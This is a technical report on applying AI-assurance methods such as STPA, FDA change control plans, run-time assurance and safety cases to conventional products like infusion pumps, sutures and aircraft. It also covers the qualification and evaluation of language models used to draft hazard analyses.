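An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The team might score a failure of the sensor that detects a blocked tube as 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 5 for detection, which multiply to 120. Multiplying the scores can mislead, because a rare but fatal failure that scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 ranks below a nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table that gives more weight to severity.

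System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the way people and equipment control one another. The team:

1. defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them;
2. draws the control structure, in this case a nurse who sets the pump and a pump that controls the flow;
3. asks how each command could be unsafe because somebody omits it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time;
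4. looks for the circumstances that would cause this.

Suppose a nurse enters 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10. The patient gets ten times the intended dose even though every part of the pump works. An FMEA that covers only the parts would miss this error, but STPA would find it at the third step.

Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues studied whether the two methods help with machine learning. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), they interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry about their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. They concluded that the methods could give structure to inconsistent risk assessments but would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the industry. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), they applied both methods to a system that generates images from text, and found hazards both in the models and in how models, users and development teams interact.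 The two studies are good evidence that the methods uncover hazards in a new field, but neither measured whether the products then harmed fewer people.

### Change plans for sutures and pacemakers

Before the FDA proposed change plans for learning software in 2019, a maker could already extend a device's expiry date without a new application if it used the test method from its original one, as FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) notes. The plans for AI made this practice more general, and in 2022 Congress opened them to every type of device. Under that law, a device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot use a plan to promise that it will fix an unsafe product later.

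The FDA's draft guidance for all devices (2024) lists changes that may suit a plan, including certain changes to materials, dimensions and components, and changes to sterilisation, packaging, transport or expiry dates that rely on well-established methods. Generally unsuitable changes include making a single-use device reusable, selling a prescription device over the counter, fixing a safety problem, and any change that may need new clinical data.

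For moderate-risk devices, the agency distinguishes between a change that significantly alters an existing risk, which may go into a plan, and one that introduces a new risk, which generally may not. For the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, it would accept only minor changes and changes in manufacturing. FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar for manufacturers, gives examples:

| Device | May suit a plan | Generally needs a new application |
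|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene suture | Another established sterilisation method; an approved dye | An added antimicrobial; an unusual braid |
| Laboratory test for potassium in blood | Keeping samples at room temperature for four hours instead of two | Testing urine; collecting samples at home |
| Pacemaker | A second supplier of a memory chip with identical specifications | A new battery chemistry |

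The maker writes the plan in about as much detail as an application for the same change, but leaves out the test results, which don't exist yet.

A sterilisation change suits this arrangement better than retraining does. In a common method, the maker exposes a strip carrying a million hardy spores to half of the planned cycle. If none survive, half a cycle has cut the population by a factor of about a million. A full cycle should then cut it by a factor of a million million, so the expected number of survivors from a million spores is one millionth. The suture maker can buy new spores for every attempt, whereas a nodule detector's test results become less reliable each time its maker reuses the test set. The suture maker also has to test the strength of the thread, because some sterilisation methods, such as radiation, weaken some plastics.

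### Replacing ethylene oxide

Manufacturers sterilise about half of the sterile devices sold in the United States with ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer in people who breathe it over long periods. The FDA wants the industry to rely on it less without causing shortages. A company that sells hundreds of products might have to prepare a separate application for each one it moves to another method.

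FDA's *Medical Device Sterilization Town Hall* (2024), a public meeting held that October as part of this effort, was largely about change plans. The officials' main example was a suture, whose maker could plan a move from one of the longest-established sterilization methods to another that the agency already knows, but not to a novel one. For the highest-risk devices, they suggested smaller changes, such as to how long products are aired after treatment. Citeline's *PCCPs Can Help Speed Device Sterilization Changes, FDA Webinar Suggests* described the meeting as an opportunity for companies that want to stop using the gas.

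At that point, the FDA had authorised more than 20 devices with change plans, but none of the plans covered sterilisation. This may be because companies had another way to change their sterilisation process. In three pilot programmes, a sterilisation company files the details of its process with the FDA, and device makers within the scope of the pilot can switch to that process without a new application.

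The plans have had limited use outside AI. FDA staff said in January 2025 that most of the applications with plans they had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. Laboratory medicine has some exceptions. The agency has suggested plans for updating the thresholds at which a test reports bacteria as resistant to an antibiotic, and MedTech Dive reported that the genetic testing company 23andMe obtained a plan in 2023.

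FDA's guidance for all devices was still a draft on 8 September 2026, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article by Medmarc, which insures device makers. FDA had listed the final version among its top priorities in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a year that ended on 30 September. The law is already in force, so a maker can apply for a plan now, but without knowing which changes FDA will favour in the final guidance.

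Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt argue in *Indeterminate Change* (2024) that the draft permits much less than Congress did. The law does not exclude changes that introduce a new risk, or major changes to the highest-risk devices. They also find some of the draft's examples odd. A suture in a new size, within the range already authorised, would probably need no application even without a plan. But the FDA would not accept a plan to redesign a circuit board in a patient monitor, although the change does not seem to create a new risk.

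This reading of the law is persuasive, and the examples do look inconsistent, but there is a practical reason for caution about new risks. A maker chooses the tests in a plan based on the hazards it knows about, so if a change creates a hazard that nobody has identified, the device can pass every test and still be dangerous. The FDA could allow a plan to cover a new risk that the maker has already identified and knows how to test. This would be closer to the law and would still protect against unidentified hazards.

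Outside the United States, makers of conventional devices have even less guidance. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, finalised a document on change plans in August 2026. The document covers only software. According to Medmarc, the forum accepts that change plans could apply to other devices but has not announced any guidance for them. A suture maker with an American plan may therefore still need separate approval for the same change elsewhere.

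### Limits around a complex aircraft function

ASTM F3269 is the aviation standard for run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks a complex function and switches control to a backup when the aircraft nears a limit. Supervision functions of this kind can also slow a robot arm. The first edition, from 2017, covered uncrewed aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The complex function may be a neural network, but it can also be a route optimiser with too many possible states to test, or bought-in software whose source code the manufacturer cannot inspect.

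The method has four main steps:

1. Engineers define the limits that the aircraft must not cross, such as a minimum height or the edge of its permitted area.
2. They build a backup that they can verify fully, for instance one that turns the aircraft round or lands it.
3. They calculate how early the backup has to take over to keep the aircraft within the limits.
4. They verify the monitor, the switch and the backup to the level that the hazard requires, and need much less evidence about the complex function.

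Suppose a small drone flies straight towards the edge of its permitted area at *v* = 20 metres per second. The monitor takes *t* = 0.5 seconds to react, and the backup then turns the drone at a bank angle *φ* of 30 degrees. In still air, with *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the drone needs

*vt* + *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*) ≈ 10 + 71 = 81 metres.

A tailwind of 8 metres per second carries the drone towards the edge during the turn, increasing the distance to about 135 metres. The calculation uses no information about how the route optimiser works. It does depend on the wind, so the manufacturer has to justify the strongest wind it assumes and keep the drone on the ground in stronger winds.

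Engineers used this arrangement before there was a standard for it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop the arrangement, describes the Boeing 777 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Its normal flight control software was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for about 25 years.

In the F-16 fighter, the pilot takes the place of the complex function. Since 2014, an onboard system has compared the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in a hard turn. These cases are unusually direct evidence of benefit, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have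 died without the system.

Run-time assurance works only if a safe backup exists. A drone can turn back, but an infusion pump delivering a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure may do as much harm by stopping as by continuing at the wrong rate. As with the robot arm, the monitor also depends on accurate measurements.

### Sensors and rules that nobody trained

ISO 21448 covers harm that a vehicle causes when everything in it works as designed. It applies when safety requires the vehicle to understand its surroundings through complex sensors and algorithms, whether or not the algorithms are learned. The first version, from 2019, was written mainly for driver assistance, which often relied on hand-written rules.

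Bridges, road signs and manhole covers all reflect radar, and a car that braked for every such reflection would be dangerous. Designers therefore programmed some cruise control systems to ignore objects that the radar had never detected moving. Suppose a car with such a system is following another at 100 km/h, and the one in front changes lane, revealing a stationary car 60 metres ahead. If the system reacted within 0.3 seconds and braked at 8 metres per second squared, the car would stop in about 57 metres. But the radar has never detected the stationary car moving, so the system ignores it and the driver has to brake.

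Under ISO 21448, engineers would record this as a known hazardous scenario and look for others with the same trigger, such as a broken-down lorry just beyond a bend. They could then add a camera to confirm what the radar has detected, or limit the speed at which the system operates. This is easier than it is for SMIRK, because they can read the rule and see which objects it excludes. Searching for unknown scenarios is no easier, since the same unexpected situations can arise on the road whether the system uses a hand-written rule or a neural network.

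Such accidents also happen outside road transport. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, with one wing low. Its reverse thrust was designed to work only when the landing gear legs on both sides carried weight, so that it could not start in the air. The second leg touched down about nine seconds after the first, which delayed the reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had followed its specification, but the specification did not account for such a landing. ISO 21448 does not apply to aircraft, so an aviation engineer could not claim compliance with it, but could still use its search for triggering conditions to identify landings that would leave one leg without weight.

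### When a method is worth borrowing

The methods borrowed from AI assurance help when engineers cannot fully specify how a product will behave, when it works in an open setting, when it changes after release, or when there is little data on its failures. AI products often meet all four conditions, but a conventional product may meet only one, and its makers then need only the method that deals with that condition. The table applies this test to a new plastic for an infusion pump's tubing and to a steel beam in an office floor.

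| Condition | Method that helps | New plastic in the pump | Steel beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that nobody can fully specify | Run-time assurance; safety case | Partly, because the plastic meets many different drugs | No, because formulas predict how it bends |
| Open setting | Search for triggering conditions | Partly, because hospitals use pumps in many ways | No, because building codes set the loads |
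| Changes after release | Change plan | Yes, because suppliers and materials change | Rarely |
| Few data on failures | Safety case; STPA | Yes, for a new plastic | No |

Suppose the pump's maker expects its supplier to stop making the plastic now used in the tubing. The maker could write a change plan that requires the pump to deliver within 5% of the set rate with the new tubing, detect blockages as quickly as before, and release no harmful substances into the drug. If the maker tests 59 sets of tubing and all of them meet the rate requirement, it can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of sets will do so, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To claim with the same confidence that at least 99% will, it would need to test 299 sets without a failure.

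Some plastics also absorb certain drugs, so the patient receives less than the pump delivers. If the new tubing might absorb a drug that the old tubing did not, the change could introduce a new risk and would probably need a new application under the FDA's draft. The maker should therefore test for absorption before writing the plan.

Safety cases have also been applied to infusion pumps. Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps. Many of the problems involved software errors, confusing screens or broken parts, and no single test would have covered them all. In 2014 the FDA recommended that makers submit a safety case with each application.

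A steel beam needs none of this. Take a beam that spans 6 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre of permanent load, mostly the floor itself, and the same again from people and furniture. The European building codes typically multiply the first by 1.35 and the second by 1.5, which gives a design load of 28.5 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest bending moment is then

28.5 × 6²/8 ≈ 128 kilonewton-metres,

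compared with 90 for the expected load. The engineer picks a beam from a catalogue that can bear it and checks how far it will sag. For ordinary buildings, the codes aim at a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over 50 years. Long experience with steel supports these factors, and a safety case for each beam would add paperwork without making the floor stronger.

The result depends on the structure as well as the material. The Millennium Bridge in London, also largely steel, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under the crowd. It stayed closed until engineers had fitted dampers. As the bridge moved, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it move more. The design codes of the time did not cover this effect, but a search for triggering conditions might have led somebody to ask what happens when thousands of pedestrians respond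 to the same movement.

### Limits of the transfer

Some methods are useful only when there is training data. A suture maker has no images to label and no network to compare with its training set, so the data stages of AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance do not apply. The advice to test on cases that did not influence the design is still useful. For example, an engineer who adjusts a formula until it fits ten crash tests should check it against an eleventh.

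The law may also dictate the procedure. An aircraft manufacturer that agrees with its aviation authority to follow DO-178C has to meet the standard's objectives, however good its monitor is, unless the authority accepts another method. A change plan is useful only where a regulator has the power to approve it.

The work required is a more common obstacle. Suppose a device maker needs two months to prepare a change plan that would save four months if it makes the change. The plan saves time on average only if the maker is more than 50% likely to make the change. Large companies can spread this work over several devices, but a small company with one pump may do better by waiting and submitting an ordinary application. Safety cases also need competent reviewers, who are already scarce.

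The evidence on outcomes is the weakest point. No trial has compared injuries between conventional products assigned to a safety case or a change plan and those assigned to the usual procedure. The F-16 system has saved lives, but it was designed for one well-understood kind of crash. The study of OHSAS 18001 gives encouraging evidence about management systems, but it does not cover any of the methods discussed here.

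### Should more industries adopt them?

The British engineer Judith Hackitt made one of the most influential arguments for using safety cases more widely. After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, she led a government review of building regulations. She found that responsibility for safety was unclear and that important information about buildings was lost between design and occupation. In her final report in 2018, she recommended safety cases for high-rise residential buildings. The Building Safety Act 2022 made them compulsory in England for occupied blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high.

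This is consistent with the conclusion about the steel beam, because the structural code still governs each beam. The safety case covers what the code for one part cannot, such as new cladding, a fire door wedged open, or a repair that leaves a hole between two flats. A block of flats meets two of the conditions because it changes after completion and its residents use it in ways the architect did not plan.

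The main argument against wider use is that people may treat a written safety case as proof that the product is safe. Leveson's warning about confirmation bias applies to a tower block as much as to a language model, and the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan contained no AI. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of that accident, proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong.

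Both sides have a point, and the four conditions help decide between them. Another layer of argument mostly adds work when a code rests on long experience and the product stays within it. If one of the conditions holds, the methods that take less effort are worth trying first. Setting the pass marks before a test takes almost no effort, and a monitor with a safe backup can replace a lot of testing.

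The English law may eventually supply some of the missing evidence. Blocks just under 18 metres tall are much like those just over, but only the taller ones need a safety case. Researchers could use fire service records to compare how often fires in each group spread beyond the flat where they started, and so begin to estimate the effect of the new regime for taller buildings. They would still have to separate the effect of the safety case from that of the other duties that begin at the same height.

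## Using AI tools to design and check conventional products

A language model may have written part of a product's control code, done a calculation or drafted the list of hazards, even if the product itself contains no AI. A mistake in that work enters the product like any other design mistake. Applying standards for AI products will not catch it, since the finished product has no learned component to examine. Conventional safety standards have rules for engineers' tools, but committees wrote them with compilers and test software in mind.

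### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

A compiler, which translates source code into the program that a machine runs, can insert an error into a product. A program that searches code for mistakes cannot do that, but it can fail to find one. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the certification company UL Solutions, explains how the current edition of the standard uses this difference to sort tools:

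- T1: the output cannot contribute to the running program. Examples are text editors and tools for managing requirements.
- T2: the tool helps with testing or verification and may miss an error, but cannot create one in the program.
- T3: the output contributes directly or indirectly to the program, as a compiler's does.

The developer needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Each new version needs qualification, which means showing that the tool is reliable enough for the job.

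Under ISO 26262, engineers assign a tool a confidence level from 1 to 3 based on its possible impact and the chance of preventing or detecting its mistakes. Level 1 requires no qualification, so a code generator may not need it if later tests are very likely to expose its errors.

Aviation's standard for tools, DO-330, has five qualification levels, and the strictest is for tools that could insert an error into the most critical software. Manufacturers can often avoid qualification by checking the tool's output. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that looks for software errors, describes both options. Developers can use the program as an aid and check its results independently. To rely on it without that check, they need a document stating what it should do, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and control over which version people use.

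The third edition of IEC 61508 may bring industrial equipment closer to this approach. The draft of its software part includes a mandatory annex on confidence in support tools (IEC, 2025). EL-Sayed describes the scheme as having four grades of confidence. A tool that generates part of the most critical safety functions needs only the lowest grade if a check of its direct output would reveal its errors, but it needs the highest if no check would reveal them.

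The current rules leave a gap for tools used in hazard analysis. A tool that drafts a list of hazards produces no code, so a developer can classify it as T1, which requires neither qualification nor a risk analysis. EL-Sayed calls this a deficiency, because mistakes in a safety analysis can still affect safety. For example, if the list omits a hazard, nobody specifies a safety function for it.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

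A compiler normally produces the same program each time from the same source code and settings, so earlier test results still apply. A language model's answers can change from run to run, and it has no specification to conform to.

Statistical testing is possible but expensive. To claim with 95% confidence that a model finds at least 99% of hazards, an engineer would need to test it on 299 independent known hazards without a failure, the same number of trials as for the infusion pump's tubing. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that qualification is slow and costly, and that standards require it again for every new version. A supplier that updates its model every few months could make the result obsolete before the product is finished.

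Checking one output is usually easier than checking the model that produced it. If a model writes a program that draws a bracket, conventional software can measure the holes regardless of how the model arrived at them. A list of hazards is an exception, because software can't measure a hazard that is missing from the list.

TR 5469 has separate usage levels, B1 and B2, for AI that engineers use only during development, but it contains no requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, the planned TS 22440 also covers AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions.

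### What language models find and miss

Medical physicists and software developers, mostly at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, used four language models to look for possible failures in a system that plans radiation treatment. The system contains AI, but the team used ordinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers also apply to infusion pumps. Experts had already analysed the system twice, and the second study listed 290 possible failures. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) report in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* that the models generated 190. The team rejected 44 (23%) as vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 new ones.

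The most serious new risk was that staff might skip a manual check because they assumed the software or a colleague had already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that several of the new risks were plausible. The models were much worse at ranking risks, with a mean score of 110 against the experts' 36. The team guided the models through repeated queries, so the experts deserve part of the credit for finding the new risks. Because the team looked only for new failures, the study does not show how many of the known ones the models would have missed.

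Models working alone did worse on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the usual method in the chemical industry. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a HAZOP as a study in which an experienced team from several disciplines questions every part of a process to find out how it could depart from the design. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared worksheets that four models produced from the same piping diagram with an expert's. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, even though only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures, the weakest kind of safeguard.

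Lee and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from real car projects. All 3,000 cases concern a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified engineers had rated each case under ISO 26262. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the ratings, and a third settled the rest.

The models identified the people at risk well, but even the best configuration chose the correct safety integrity level only 53% of the time. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models wrongly assigned no integrity level to 14.9% of the cases that needed one. When Wu and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, that share rose to 41.0%. Such a mistake could remove the requirement for a safety function even though the hazard had been listed.

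Models also made the opposite mistake of choosing too strict a level. In one case, a car was slowing down at 40 km/h with somebody crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision and chose level B, while a model chose D, the strictest. This kind of error wastes money but is less dangerous. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test them on its own kind of product.

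The nearest direct comparison of what people and models miss concerns usability defects. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human inspectors found 57% of the defects and Google's Gemini found 43%, but together they found 84%. About 8% of the inspectors' reports were false, compared with 17% of Gemini's. Hazards may differ from usability defects, but the result supports using a model alongside human analysis.

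### The order of the work

Companies can try to save time on a hazard analysis by having an AI model write a draft and an engineer correct it. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this can produce a worse analysis than an engineer working alone. The draft influences which hazards the engineer thinks of, and checking its entries takes time away from looking for others. Engineers may also doubt a hazard that the model did not mention, and managers may shorten the schedule.

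Siddique illustrates the effect with assumed numbers. An engineer alone finds 85% of hazards and the model finds 65%. While reviewing the draft, the engineer keeps only about 10% of their normal ability to find hazards that the model missed. Together they find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

Siddique estimates that engineers keep 90% of their normal ability if they finish an analysis before asking the model for gaps. Nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, and the 10% for the draft-first method, in which the model writes the first analysis, is a severe assumption. But engineers would have to keep about two-thirds of their normal ability for the draft-first method to match working alone. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

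Engineers who review AI-drafted HAZOP worksheets are likely to face time pressure. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Reviewing them at three minutes a row would take ten hours, not including the time needed to look for missing hazards.

### A framework for dividing the work

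Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast proposed a more formal approach in October 2026. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides a project into small units of work and assigns each a type:

| Type | What the AI does | What makes the result acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A | Produces the result | A fixed, repeatable check against an approved rule |
| B | Produces the result | A statistical check, calibrated on many similar cases for one version of the model |
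| C, adjudicate | Writes a draft | An authorised person accepts it |
| C, assist | Gives advice | An authorised person produces the result |
| D | Nothing | An established conventional tool produces it |
| E | Nothing | Usually, people do the work |

The team keeps an established tool if it already does the job and AI would add nothing useful. The team can use types A and B only when the check exists and there is evidence that it works. Otherwise, a person has to judge the draft. For each unit, the team records the requirement, the acceptance method, the supporting evidence and any fallback if the result fails. The team may use AI only once it has the required evidence.

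Tan also derives a condition under which an automatic check improves on the existing process. Suppose the check admits a share *P* of the AI's results. Among these cases, the existing process would have got a share *q* wrong. A share *η* of the admitted results break the approved rule, and a share *γ* satisfy the rule but not the real requirement. If the fallback handles rejected cases as well as the existing process would have, the share of correct results rises by at least

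*P*(*q* − *η* − *γ*).

With *P* = 80%, *q* = 5%, *η* = 1% and *γ* = 2%, the gain is at least 1.6 percentage points. If *γ* is 5%, the formula no longer guarantees a gain, no matter how reliably the software applies the rule.

Tan tested the framework on a structural analysis of an aluminium wing spar, the main beam of a wing, which he divided into 17 units. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generated the spar's geometry, and conventional software calculated the stresses. Tan had first tried the checking software on 32 cases, including altered designs that it had to reject. The AI's design passed all 23 checks at the first attempt.

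At the highest load, the calculated stress in the spar's flange was 247 megapascals, about half of what the metal can take before it deforms permanently. But the figure had been 183 before the software divided the spar into smaller elements. The difference was 26% of the new figure and the rules allowed only 5%, so the result did not pass and Tan had to judge it himself. The peak stress had appeared at the tip of the spar, which the approved rule did not account for.

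An engineer without rules fixed in advance could easily have accepted 247 as comfortably low. But the study is weak evidence that the framework reduces errors, because Tan wrote the rules, did the reviews, ran the workflow only once and did not compare the results with those of engineers working without AI.

### A hazard study for a dosing pump

One example is a pump that adds chlorine solution to drinking water and has a conventional controller. Water flows past at 100,000 litres an hour and needs 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, or 100 grams an hour. The solution contains 100 grams of chlorine per litre, so the pump should deliver one litre an hour.

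In a HAZOP, the team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow. A language model might draft these rows:

| Guide word | Model's draft | The team's finding |
|---|---|---|
| No | The tank runs empty and untreated water reaches homes; an alarm warns the operator | Valid, if the drawing shows an alarm |
| More | The operator enters 10 litres an hour instead of 1; training prevents this | Valid, but a limit in the controller is a better safeguard |
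| Reverse | The motor turns backwards and sucks water into the tank | False, because the valves in this type of pump keep the flow in one direction |

The draft omits what happens if the water stops while the pump keeps running. In six minutes, the pump would push a tenth of a litre of solution, containing 10 grams of chlorine, into the still pipe. If this mixed with the first 500 litres after the flow resumed, that water would contain 20 milligrams of chlorine per litre, 20 times the target. The pump needs an interlock that stops it when the water stops. The interlock is a safety function, so the team also has to decide how reliable it must be.

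The team should therefore make its own list of hazards from the drawings before anyone sees the model's. It can then ask the model what the list is missing and judge each suggestion. Fraunhofer IKS has built a hazard identification tool that also leaves engineers in charge. The tool limits the model's role and has fixed checkpoints and a standard output format. The institute found that simply asking a model to list hazards often gives results that are hard to trace to their inputs or review systematically.

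The outputs need different checks:

| Model's output | Suitable check | Independent human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve and sensor numbers | Conventional software compares them with the drawing | No, if engineers have tested the software |
| Dose calculation | An engineer repeats it with an established tool | Yes, especially of the units and inputs |
| Proposed hazards and safeguards | The team accepts or rejects each one | Yes |
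| Completeness of the list | The team compares it with its own earlier list | Yes; this is the most important review |
| Risk ratings and the interlock's integrity level | The team makes its own estimate first | Yes |
| Code for the interlock | Somebody else writes tests from the requirements and tries the pump with the water off | Yes |

An independent reviewer here is someone who did not prompt the model and works from the drawings and requirements. A second language model is not a substitute, because both models may overlook the stopped water. Tan cites a study of more than 350 models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different suppliers.

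The drafting tool can also fail in ways unrelated to the pump. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards such as an unrecorded request to the model, instructions that change between runs, and a report issued with unresolved errors. The team should save the prompt, the model version and the full answer with the hazard study. If the pump later overdoses the water, an investigator can find out whether the model missed the hazard or the team rejected it.
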